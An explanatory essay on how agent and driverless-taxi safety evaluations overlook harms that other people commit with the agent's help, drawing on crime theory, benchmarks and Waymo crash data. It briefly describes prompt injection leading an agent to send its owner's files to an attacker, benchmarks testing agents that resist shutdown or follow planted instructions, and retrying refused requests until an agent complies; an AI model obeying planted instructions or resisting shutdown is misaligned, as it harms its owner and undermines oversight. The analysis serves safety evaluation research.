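# Why safety evaluations of autonomous agents miss harms caused by other people

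## What agent safety evaluations score and which harms they leave out

A safety evaluation of an autonomous agent uses tests or records of the agent's use to estimate how much harm it is likely to cause. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model that can send email or operate a computer, and driverless taxi companies publish crash figures for a similar purpose. The evaluations usually examine the agent's own conduct, such as whether it hits a pedestrian, deletes the wrong files or agrees to help with a crime. But some harm also depends on another person, who chooses to do wrong and finds it easier because the agent is there.

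A driverless taxi is taking a woman home late at night when a man steps into the road. The car brakes and stops a few metres short of him, as its designers intended. He walks to her window and stands so close that the car will not pull away. He then threatens her until she lowers the window and hands over her phone.

In the other case, a customer of an online document service asks its software agent for a tenancy agreement. The flat exists, the customer has the right to let it, and the agent writes an agreement that is accurate and legally sound. The customer then sends it to six applicants, takes a deposit from each and disappears.

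Both agents pass a test that checks only for the agent's own errors. The car touched nobody and broke no traffic rule, and a lawyer would find nothing to correct in the agreement.

### Agents and the people around them

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, lists a system only if it works with little supervision, pursues goals that take planning, changes its surroundings through tools and adapts to new tasks. A driverless taxi would not meet the adaptability requirement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2026) also sets self-driving cars aside as narrow systems. Comparing the two invented cases requires a broader definition, in which an agent is a system that takes actions by itself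 over many steps, in the physical world or in software.

People encounter an agent as part of a deployment, which is the agent together with the place, service, rules and staff that its owner combines it with. The taxi's deployment includes the street at night, the door locks and anyone who may be watching the cameras from a control room.

Three roles recur across deployments. The owner is the person or organisation that runs the agent and whose instructions it should follow. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) adds that the owner gives the agent access to its resources and answers for what the agent does. A user is a person the agent serves, such as a passenger or a customer. An outsider is a person near the agent, or able to reach it, who is neither owner nor user. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, similarly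 distinguishes "operators", "users" and "non-principal humans", who take part in a conversation but are not people the model acts for. "Outsider" is a broader term that also includes a pedestrian who never communicates with the agent and a stranger who leaves text on a web page for it to find.

A person's role does not indicate whether they are dangerous. In the taxi case, an outsider robs a user, while in the tenancy case, a user defrauds outsiders. One person can also hold two roles, such as a programmer who builds an agent and then works with it.

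### Own-error harm and enabled harm

Own-error harm comes from the agent's mistake or misbehaviour, such as when it causes a collision. Enabled harm requires a person's wrongful choice, which the deployment made easier, more likely or worse.

The last clause matters as much as the wrongful choice. If the man would have robbed the woman just as readily at a bus stop, the deployment did not enable the robbery, even though it happened in a taxi. The fraudulent landlord could perhaps have copied a tenancy agreement from a website in five minutes, in which case the agent added very little. Both invented cases are therefore only candidates for enabled harm until we compare them with what would have happened otherwise.

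A single event can also involve both kinds of harm. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows their instructions instead of its owner's. If the agent then sends the owner's files to the attacker, the harm results from both the attacker's decision to steal and the agent's mistake in obeying.

Anthropic distinguishes harms an AI causes directly from harms it facilitates that occur through "the free actions of a third party", and generally regards direct harms as worse. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches lockpicking to a student who later breaks into one. This distinction ranks blame, so an evaluator can still record that a harm happened and that the deployment contributed to it, while leaving open whether it should lower the agent's own score.

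Staufer and colleagues instead contrast chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on their output, with agents, which can cause harm directly, for example by breaking into a website. This is a fair account of what agents add, but agents can also cause harm through other people. An agent that can draft, check and send an agreement is at least as useful to a fraudster as a chatbot.

### The five parts of an evaluation

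An evaluation begins with a hazard list, the harms that the evaluators have decided to look for. The benchmark *ATBench* (2026) describes financial harm as "agent behaviors that cause direct or indirect monetary loss", and most of the other entries on its list also start from something the agent does or fails to do. If every entry describes the agent's conduct, the list leaves out harms that other people cause, such as a stranger's threat.

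Broader lists of risks cover some of these harms but not all of them. The international report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The tenancy fraud is clearly malicious use. The robbery is harder to classify, because nothing malfunctioned and the man did not use the AI in any ordinary sense; he took advantage of the fact that it would stop. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, has a heading for safety with respect to adversaries, but a safe system under that heading is one that withstands attacks on itself. This leaves out the robbery, because the man at the window targets the passenger without attacking the car's software.

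Evaluators use the hazard list to choose scenarios, which are test situations that specify a setting, the people in it, their aims and what they are able to do. A scenario misses harms caused by other people when it contains only a task and some tools, with nobody who stands to gain by doing wrong. Participants at Alur's workshop agreed that safety depends on context, and gave the example of a robot that spills water in a laboratory or in the home of someone who needs assistance. Besides varying who might get hurt, as this example does, scenarios for enabled harm must vary who might cause the harm.

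A judge, which may be a person, a program or an AI model, applies a scoring rule to decide whether a test run contained harm, usually by reading the trajectory, the record of what the agent did and said. If the rule covers only forbidden acts by the agent, the evaluation misses harms caused by other people, and a run passes when the agent acts correctly but someone else then commits a crime.

How much an AI judge misses depends on what it can inspect. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) describe an agent that sends the requested slides to the requested mailing list. The trajectory looks like routine office email, but the list includes an address outside the company, which only an inspection of the mail system would reveal. The researchers gave an AI judge either the trajectory or access to the computer as the agent had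 left it. Of 127 harms on which both versions gave a verdict, both caught 66 and both missed 18. The version that inspected the computer caught 33 that the other missed, and the version that read the trajectory caught 10 that the first missed.

In two of the three test collections, the trajectory judge overlooked 31 harms, and for 27 of them its stated reason was that the agent was authorised, following instructions or doing something routine. Setia and colleagues counted these phrases without checking whether they led to the verdicts, so the count only hints at the cause. But an agent is also following instructions when it helps a user who means harm. A judge that inspected the computer as well would still miss the six deposits, because they reach the landlord's bank account after the test is over.

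A result means little without a baseline, which is what would have happened without the deployment. Evaluators who compare only the agent's error rate with a human driver's or clerk's ignore how passers-by and customers would have behaved with that human present. One established method, the uplift study, does account for other people by measuring how much better they do at a harmful task, such as planning a cyberattack, with an AI system than without it. The Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety describes such studies as particularly relevant to malicious use. They are better suited to people who want an AI system's help, such as a fraudster, than to people who exploit how an agent behaves, such as a robber who wants a self-driving car to stand still.

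The last part is incident records, which are reports of what went wrong in real use. Analysts often calculate a rate by dividing the number of incidents by the exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or tasks completed. One safety measure raised at Alur's workshop was "miles driven without accident." Incident records miss harms caused by other people when the reporting form covers only crashes and malfunctions. A robbery in an undamaged car, for example, is then reported to the police but left out of the safety figures.

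Staufer and colleagues found that developers had published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 software agent products they examined. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks and report that nobody has validated benchmark results against incidents from real deployments.

### Three routes to enabled harm, and what tests already cover

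Enabled harm happens in three ways. Someone attacks the people the agent serves, as the man in the road did and as has happened to passengers of real driverless taxis. Someone directs the agent to do wrong, either as a user who orders a batch of fraudulent emails or as an outsider who plants instructions in a web page. Or someone misuses work the agent did properly, as the landlord with six deposits did.

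Direction is the easiest of these to test, because the evaluator can score whether the agent complied or refused. Safety researchers already test it. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in the survey by Li and colleagues, sets 110 basic tasks across 11 kinds of harm, including fraud and cybercrime, and measures whether agents carry them out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests of malicious coding, malicious computer use, influence campaigns and prompt injection. Zhang and Jiang argue that existing benchmarks focus so much on crimes against third parties that they neglect harm to the owner.

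The survey allows a rough count. Li and colleagues sorted the 40 benchmarks by the source of the pressure towards harm:

| Source of the pressure | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Hostile material in the agent's surroundings | 13 |
| Other AI agents | 9 |
| The task itself, such as a target that rewards rule-breaking | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A user who asks for something harmful | 4 |

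In 17 of the 40 benchmarks, the challenge comes from a harmful request or hostile material. The survey's scheme has no heading for a person who attacks a passenger, or for one who later uses an agent's faultless work to commit a crime, though a benchmark filed under an existing heading may still include such a person. The survey covers only agents built on language models, so it has little relevance to driverless taxis.

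A model that reliably refuses harmful requests from its user can still follow harmful instructions planted in the text it reads. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had one of the best results on AgentHarm, which tests harmful user requests, with an unsafe score of 0.04 out of 1. On AgentDojo, which tests planted instructions, the attacks on it succeeded every time. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm, 0.74, and the best on AgentDojo, 0.40. How well a model refuses harmful requests is presumably an even poorer guide to what happens when it has nothing to refuse.

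Agent safety evaluations commonly leave out the surrounding situation. Zhang and Jiang show why it matters even for a single email. Forwarding a message to an outside address is harmless if the owner trusts the recipient and a leak if not, so a filter that checks only the content of the action cannot distinguish the two cases. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposed testing at three layers: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society at large. In 2026 the Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety still found that audits of AI systems together with the organisations and settings around them were uncommon.

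Li and colleagues classed 34 of the 40 benchmarks as sandboxed, meaning that the agent works in an isolated test environment. Evaluators can still simulate other people in such an environment, but simulation can make the results harder to interpret. In the test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test had apparently become too easy to be informative and partly because the campaign's targets were simulated.

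## How deploying an agent makes wrongdoing by others easier

In 1979 the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed that a theft or an assault happens only when a motivated offender meets a suitable target in a place with no capable guardian. They called this routine activity theory because everyday routines, such as going out to work, affect how often these conditions occur together. A guardian is anyone whose presence makes an offence less likely, even if they are not brave or don't know they are preventing it. Felson's *Those Who Discourage Crime* gives the example of a retired person whose presence at home discourages burglary there and perhaps next door.

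Linning (2025), in *Residents Matter Most*, compares the three conditions for crime to heat, fuel and oxygen, all of which a fire needs. If a guardian leaves, crime can rise even though nobody has become more inclined to commit it. A company that replaces a worker with an agent may therefore remove a guardian and make crime more likely, even if the agent makes no errors.

Later versions of the theory divide the guardian's work into three roles. Guardians in the narrow sense watch over targets, handlers such as parents restrain likely offenders, and managers look after places. Felson's list of managers, taken from the criminologist John Eck, includes bus drivers. *Place Managers and Crime Places* also counts buses and trains among the places where managers control access and regulate conduct. A taxi driver looks after both the passenger, as a possible target, and the car, as a place, and "guardian"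 is a convenient word for both jobs.

### What a taxi driver does besides driving

Some of a driver's protective work is deliberate and some comes simply from sitting there. Cameras and remote staff can take over parts of it:

| What a driver does | What cameras and remote staff can do instead |
|---|---|
| Witnesses an offence | Record it, often more accurately than a driver would remember it |
| Deters by being present | Deter people who notice the cameras and fear identification |
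| Refuses a passenger | Block an account, but not easily a stranger who gets in with the account holder |
| Drives away from danger | Move the car only if its safety rules allow it to pass the person in the way |
| Calls for help | Call the police and speak to the passenger |

The replacement works best for witnessing incidents and calling for help. A robotaxi in California stopped, called 911 and waited for the police after teenagers used it for toy-gun drive-bys, according to Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026). But remote staff cannot step between a passenger and an attacker, and they may respond too slowly. Felson argues that if three people have to act before anyone confronts an offender, the offender may already have finished and fled. An alert from a car passes through a similar chain, going first to a control room and then to the police.

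Even a trivial physical job needs someone there in person. When a passenger leaves a robotaxi's door open, someone has to come and shut it. Ars Technica's *What if riders don't close a robotaxi door after a ride?* (2026) suggests using the delivery service DoorDash.

Removing the driver can also prevent crime. Some drivers assault passengers, and the same article points out that properly programmed vehicles will not get "drunk, high, abusive, or violent". Drivers are safer too, because people who act as guardians can get hurt. The Dutch railway company NS, in *Public safety*, reports a substantial increase in injuries among its safety staff in 2024. Routine activity theory therefore implies that driverless taxis reduce crimes by and against drivers but increase some crimes by other people. Data are needed to determine whether crime rises or falls overall.

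Some passengers think of the driver as protection. *Designing for Passengers' Information Needs on Fellow Travelers* (Flohr, Schuß and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which millennials saw a driver as "a kind of 'guardian'", and other studies in which people worried most about sharing driverless rides at night. These worries matter to companies that want to sell rides, but fear of crime does not always rise and fall with the amount of crime.

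### Staff return to Dutch trams

Dutch public transport is a useful test of the theory because it lost many of its guardians and later got some back. The transport companies removed conductors in 1963 to save money, and drivers made fewer checks once ticket-stamping machines were introduced from 1966. Fare-dodging and vandalism increased. In late 1984 the government announced that it would pay for about 1,200 young people to check tickets, help passengers and keep order on trams and metros in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. Bus passengers also had to board past the driver again.

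*Crime prevention that works* (van Andel, 1988), published by the Dutch justice ministry, evaluated the first two years. Of the passengers surveyed in 1985, 11% had seen someone attacked or harassed in the previous three months, and 5% had been victims themselves. A year later the figures were 3% and 2%. On the Amsterdam metro, the share of passengers without a valid ticket fell from 23.5% to 6.5%. On trams in The Hague it fell less, from 13.7% to 9.5%, evidently because the new staff there were less "capable" in the theory's sense. They could not fine anyone, and a fare-dodger who saw them on board could wait for the next tram.

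The results fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than the fall from 11% to 3% suggests. The evaluation had no comparison city. Van Andel's first ticket count was in March 1985, but the first passenger survey was not until November, so some of the new staff were probably already at work during the "before" survey. Tram drivers experienced no less aggression than before, and the new staff thought they had achieved least on safety. The share of passengers who sometimes felt unsafe fell only from 27% to 24%.

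The evidence on vandalism is even less clear. Graffiti inside Rotterdam's staffed metro stations fell by roughly 30%, but the companies had to replace twice as many windows at street tram and bus shelters over the same period. Some vandals may have moved to places without staff.

The trams had a driver all along, but the driver had little contact with the passengers and did not keep order among them. A person on board is therefore not automatically a capable guardian. A taxi driver sits within arm's length of the passengers and is probably a better guardian, but this cannot be confirmed from the Dutch figures. Those figures also measure what happened when staff came back, and taking a driver away might not have the reverse effect of the same size.

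The Netherlands has since combined the two kinds of protection. The government has allocated €12 million to equip all 3,500 train conductors with body cameras, according to Dutch News' *All 3500 Dutch train conductors to have bodycams by end of year* (2026).

### The game between a pedestrian and a cautious car

The lack of a guardian partly explains why nobody stopped the man who robbed the woman in the taxi. He also relied on the car staying still during the robbery. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse how people respond to cars that reliably give way.

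*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats crossing the street as a version of the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Even where they have priority, pedestrians usually let cars go first, because a driver may be drunk or distracted and the pedestrian has far more to lose. A self-driving car that always brakes removes most of that risk, so people can cross "with impunity" provided the car has room to stop.

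A short inequality expresses the choice. Let *b* be the benefit to a pedestrian of stepping out, *q* the chance that the car hits her, and *c* the cost to her if it does, in the same units as *b*. She steps out when

*b* > *qc*

Suppose that *b* is 1 and *c* is 1,000. If human drivers fail to stop one time in 500, the expected harm from stepping out is 1,000/500, or 2. That is twice the benefit, so she waits. If a self-driving car fails to stop one time in 100,000, the expected harm is 0.01, so she goes. The threshold is *q* = *b*/*c*, which is one in 1,000 here. These figures are invented, but they show that a lower *q* alone can change her decision, even though she values her time and safety exactly as before.

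The same low *q* saves lives. Millard-Ball expects slower cars in dense city centres and sees a chance to build streets around pedestrians. A robber faces the same inequality with a larger *b*, because stopping the car gives him access to the people inside.

Fear of injury is only one of the things that restrain people. Let *p* be the chance that someone identifies the person who interferes, and *f* the penalty that follows. The condition for interfering then becomes

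*b* > *qc* + *pf*

If *p* is 1/50 and *f* is 100, the last term is 2, and the pedestrian waits again no matter how carefully the car drives. A human driver adds to both terms, since the driver might brake too late and might also get out, shout or phone the police. A company that lowers *q* by removing the driver can compensate by making identification or punishment more likely, or by reducing what people gain by stopping the car.

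The prediction also depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars drive themselves, a condition from Millard-Ball's paper that The Drive reports in *Pedestrians could bully self-driving cars into traffic jam hell*. While most cars still have human drivers, a pedestrian who mistakes one of them for a self-driving car may die.

### Whether people exploit cautious cars

Researchers have tested this prediction mainly on people in a hurry and hardly at all on robbers. In an early experiment, *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and sent the apparently empty car towards pedestrians and cyclists on the Stanford campus. They found little sign that people exploited the car. The 67 participants generally dealt with it smoothly, and pedestrians had trouble only when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. But pedestrians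 had the right of way there anyway, and a single encounter taught them little about how such a car behaves. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* suggests that some people may become more careful around an automated car because nobody in it makes eye contact, though it also raises the opposite possibility.

Later studies do find that people act less cautiously around automated vehicles. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a field test with 18 drivers in the Netherlands. The drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car that appeared to drive itself than in front of an ordinary car, and they left less room after overtaking it. Telling them good things about the automated car's behaviour led to closer encounters. The game predicts this if the information lowered their estimate of *q*.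 *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a greater intention, as pedestrians, to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers.

Evidence from real traffic points the same way but is harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of the human driver, and a difference remained among cars at similar speeds. But gaps of less than 5 metres were less common ahead of the Waymo (9.1% of cut-ins, against 14.4%). If drivers thought they could get away with any cut-in ahead of a Waymo, one would expect these very short gaps to be more common there.

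The recordings also cannot show what the drivers intended. Some may have exploited the car, while others may just have learned that it brakes reliably. Alhuraish and colleagues add that the Waymo keeps a longer distance from the vehicle in front, which may create the space for these manoeuvres.

Some drivers admit to exploiting robotaxis. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs, even when it is not her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that the cars' cautious driving let other vehicles cut in.

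The most direct evidence about motive comes from *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), in which 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real self-driving vehicle. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and an operator on board could cut the power. The operator made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one. When Soni and Fox fitted a game of chicken to all the crossings, the best match treated a collision as only as bad as a three-second delay. That would be absurd on a real road, but it makes sense for people who trust somebody else to prevent the collision.

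Soni and Fox had given their vehicle a strategy that always kept some chance of not giving way, to discourage people from pushing in. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that people in an online driving experiment took the right of way from a self-driving car, but repeated this significantly less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo has made its cars less deferential.

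Caution is thus partly a design choice, and assertive driving may well deter people who only want to save a few seconds. It does much less to protect a passenger under threat, because the man standing beside the window can safely assume that no company is likely to let its car drive at him.

### How software agents change a wrongdoer's calculation

A software agent also changes what a wrongdoer can expect to gain and lose, mainly by doing work he would otherwise do himself. Suppose a fraudster takes £1,000 from one in every 500 people he writes to, so that each message brings in £2 on average. If a convincing personal message takes him 20 minutes to produce, he makes £6 an hour, less than he would earn in an honest job. If an agent can research, write and send one for 10 pence, he makes £1.90 a message and can profit by sending thousands. A fall in cost can therefore make a fraud worthwhile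 even if it succeeds no more often than before. These figures are again invented, and controlled trials are needed to find out how much agents help.

Agents can also reduce the skill that fraud requires. The landlord in the invented tenancy case did not need to know any law to produce a sound agreement, and an agent could have written it in a language he does not speak. Clumsy documents expose some frauds, so his victims lose a warning sign.

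One person can also set many automated systems in motion. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos* (2026) reports that a prankster got 50 driverless taxis ordered to the same street. If people had been driving, the first few to arrive might have worked out what was happening and warned the rest.

The closest parallel to the missing taxi driver is the missing employee. A fraud too large for one person needs staff, and any of them may refuse, ask an awkward question or go to the police. Felson's examples of people who discourage crime include an accountant on the way to lunch who asks a suspicious person in a shop, "May I help you?", even though preventing theft is not the accountant's job. In a letting office, a clerk who both drew up agreements and banked deposits could notice six deposits for one flat, but an agent that only drafts the agreements never sees the deposits.

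A few employees can stop many harmful schemes even if each is unlikely to object. Suppose a scheme needs the help of five people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that all five go along is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the scheme fails about 41% of the time. If all five are replaced with one agent that refuses the same request 10% of the time, the scheme succeeds on the first attempt 90% of the time. If the user can rephrase the request and try again with the same odds, it succeeds within two attempts 99% of the time.

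Even an agent that refused a harmful request nine times in ten would probably comply within seven attempts, if the attempts were independent and nobody closed the account in the meantime. An employee who has refused once is likely to remember it and may have warned a colleague, but many agents start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. A provider can partly make up for this by tracking repeated attempts.

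Employees, like drivers, are not always a safeguard. Some obey a dishonest boss because they need the job, and some steal. An agent that reliably refused harmful requests would also refuse the boss's, and threatening to fire it would not work. GPT-5.4 came close to refusing reliably on the openly harmful requests in AgentHarm. Harmful requests that look legitimate are harder to refuse reliably, and a dishonest employer can also look for an agent with weaker safeguards.

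### Where the comparison with a missing driver fails

A driverless taxi always removes a potential guardian, because a taxi ride used to include a driver. But many uses of software agents replace nobody. For example, a fraudster who uses an agent to forge a tenancy agreement would otherwise have forged it alone at home, with no clerk to notice. The agent may still have saved him time or improved the document, but an evaluator who looked only for a missing employee would overlook that help.

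Routine activity theory also fits the taxi better than it fits a software agent. It describes people and targets that meet at a particular time and place, while a fraudster and his victims may never be in the same country. Felson notes that the theory originally took offenders as given. That is reasonable for the robber, because the taxi did not make him any stronger. But a software agent can enable someone who was already willing to commit fraud, which adds capable offenders as well as removing guardians.

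The *qc* term has no real counterpart in software either, because a fraudster runs no risk of injury when he types a request. The risks that restrain him are refusal, a closed account and identification. The provider of a software agent can therefore make misuse riskier for the wrongdoer without putting anyone in physical danger, which a taxi company cannot do.

A software agent can also act as a guardian itself, because its user has to tell it what to do and the instructions sometimes reveal the purpose, as when someone asks for a batch of fraudulent emails. A driverless taxi has much less evidence of a person's purpose, since a man who steps into the road may be lost, drunk or about to commit a robbery. The tenancy fraud is more like the taxi case, because the landlord asked for the same document that an honest landlord would need.

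## What crash rates leave out about driverless taxis

The woman in the hypothetical taxi case gets home without her phone, but the car hasn't hit anyone. Companies and regulators judge driverless taxis by their crash rates, so her trip improves the car's record because it adds a few miles and no crashes.

The most detailed crash statistics for driverless taxis come from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. Other operators release little or no mileage data, so researchers comparing driverless taxis with human drivers have had to study Waymo.

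### How Waymo calculates its crash rate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For each kind of crash, it divides the number of its vehicles involved by the miles driven. It then compares the result with the rate for human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
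|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Anybody injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo had about 182, which gives its figure of 841 fewer. It had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

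The human rate is harder to calculate, because many drivers never report their crashes. Waymo starts from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

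*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), an early paper by Waymo's own researchers, shows how much this last correction matters. Over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. The correction raised the rate for human drivers from 1.92 to 2.80, so Waymo's rate was 85% lower than the human rate with the correction and 79% lower without it.

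Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as a human driver if someone compared it with the first figure. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles for both its robotaxis and human drivers.

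### Other people's collisions are already in the figures

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and it counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. If a drunk driver hits a Waymo and hurts its passenger, the crash goes into Waymo's total. The robbery is missing from that total because it involved no collision, not because someone else committed it.

Other people seem to be responsible for most of the crashes in the data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crashes between 2021 and 2024 involving automated cars from several companies. They judged the automated car to be the likely main contributor in only 23 of the 159 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

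*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern in rear-end crashes severe enough to injure someone, set off an airbag or require a tow truck. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle rear-ended them. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every rear-end crash has one vehicle in front and one behind.

Waymo's advantage is also smallest in these collisions. The company has less control over the driver behind its car than over how the car drives. It reports 88 injury crashes of this type, nearly half of its total, against the 169 it would expect from human drivers. That is a 48% reduction, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

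Driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary no more often than human-driven ones, which is some evidence against the idea that cautious cars provoke some of these collisions by braking abruptly. Jang acknowledges that if they did, the comparison would look too favourable to the driverless cars.

### How far the crash comparison can be trusted

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Using a different method from Waymo's, they read the operators' written accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to the expensive sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

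Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that passed or might have passed this test in about 50 million miles. That rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% below the human rate of 4.06. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven few miles there by the end of 2024. Waymo's own newer figures, which use different crash categories, show the same large reductions in Austin as in the other cities.

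There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average human driver, but Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate does not make a deployment "safe". The human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so a company's cars could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Kusano and colleagues also wrote that a lower crash rate does not, by itself, show that a system is free of unreasonable risk. Waymo judges that using a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, which it prepares before releasing new software.

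Waymo's main claim is that it makes roads safer, and the figures support it. They show an 82% reduction in injury crashes, but that number doesn't measure other harms to passengers.

### Why miles are a poor measure of exposure to crime

Driverless taxis spend part of their time empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a car with nobody in it. Across all operators, Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car.

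When a driverless taxi is empty, fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Jang found that, among the more severe crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human driver. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap, although this estimate is based on only 80 crashes with people on board.

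Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to pedestrians and to people in other vehicles, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Since airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes, empty cars are unlikely to explain most of its advantage.

Crash rates should include the miles a taxi drives empty, because an empty car can still hit someone, but rates of robberies or threats against passengers should include only the miles driven with a passenger on board. If a fleet drives 10 million miles, 4 million of them empty, and its passengers report 12 threats, the rate is 1.2 threats per million total miles but 2 per million miles with a passenger on board.

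Mileage also leaves out the time a car spends standing still, when a passenger is easiest to reach. If a man holds a car at the kerb for ten minutes, the passenger is in danger for longer, but the mileage stays the same. Passenger trips, or hours with a passenger on board, would better measure exposure to this sort of crime.

### What operators must report to the federal government

Waymo takes its crash data from reports it is legally required to file. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and is due to run until April 2028.

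Crash rates depend on the definition of a crash, which is "any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user" or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A car that touches nothing can also be involved if its driving contributed to someone else's collision. The automated system must have been in use at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

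The company has five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle had to be towed. It reports other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. It must report crashes below that amount only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

Under the order, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper article about a crash is enough to create a duty to report, even before the company has checked the facts. But a newspaper article about a passenger threatened at knifepoint creates no such duty, because it doesn't describe a crash.

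Applying the definition to some possible events shows where the boundary lies:

| Event | Reportable under the federal order? | Included in Waymo's crash comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| A driver deliberately rams an occupied car and puts a passenger in hospital | Yes | Yes, as an injury crash |
| A man kicks a dent in the door | Probably, since a pedestrian and the car have made damaging contact | No, if nobody is hurt |
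| A man stands in front of the car and threatens the passenger | No | No |
| One passenger assaults another | No | No |
| A burglar leaves the scene in a driverless taxi | No | No |

A kick in the door is a borderline case, and even if an operator reported it, a researcher might discard it as not a collision. Teoh and colleagues excluded 76 incidents they did not consider crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. Jang used an AI model to sort the reports and instructed it to exclude events such as a third party opening a door against a stationary car. Both decisions make sense in a study of driving, but they also remove some of the few records that an attack might leave.

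### What changed in June 2025

Earlier versions of the order required a report for damage of any amount. Waymo (2025) explains in the release notes to its data that the new thresholds depend on which car hits the other. The company must report a crash if a Waymo bumps another car and causes $500 of damage, but need not report one if the other car bumps the Waymo and causes the same damage without injury. No human crash statistics have this asymmetry, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate of minor damage with that of human drivers.

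The change also affects what the data show about other people's behaviour. When a driver deliberately nudged a driverless car to get past it, the collision would previously have appeared in the federal files. Now it may not appear if the damage is slight and nobody is hurt.

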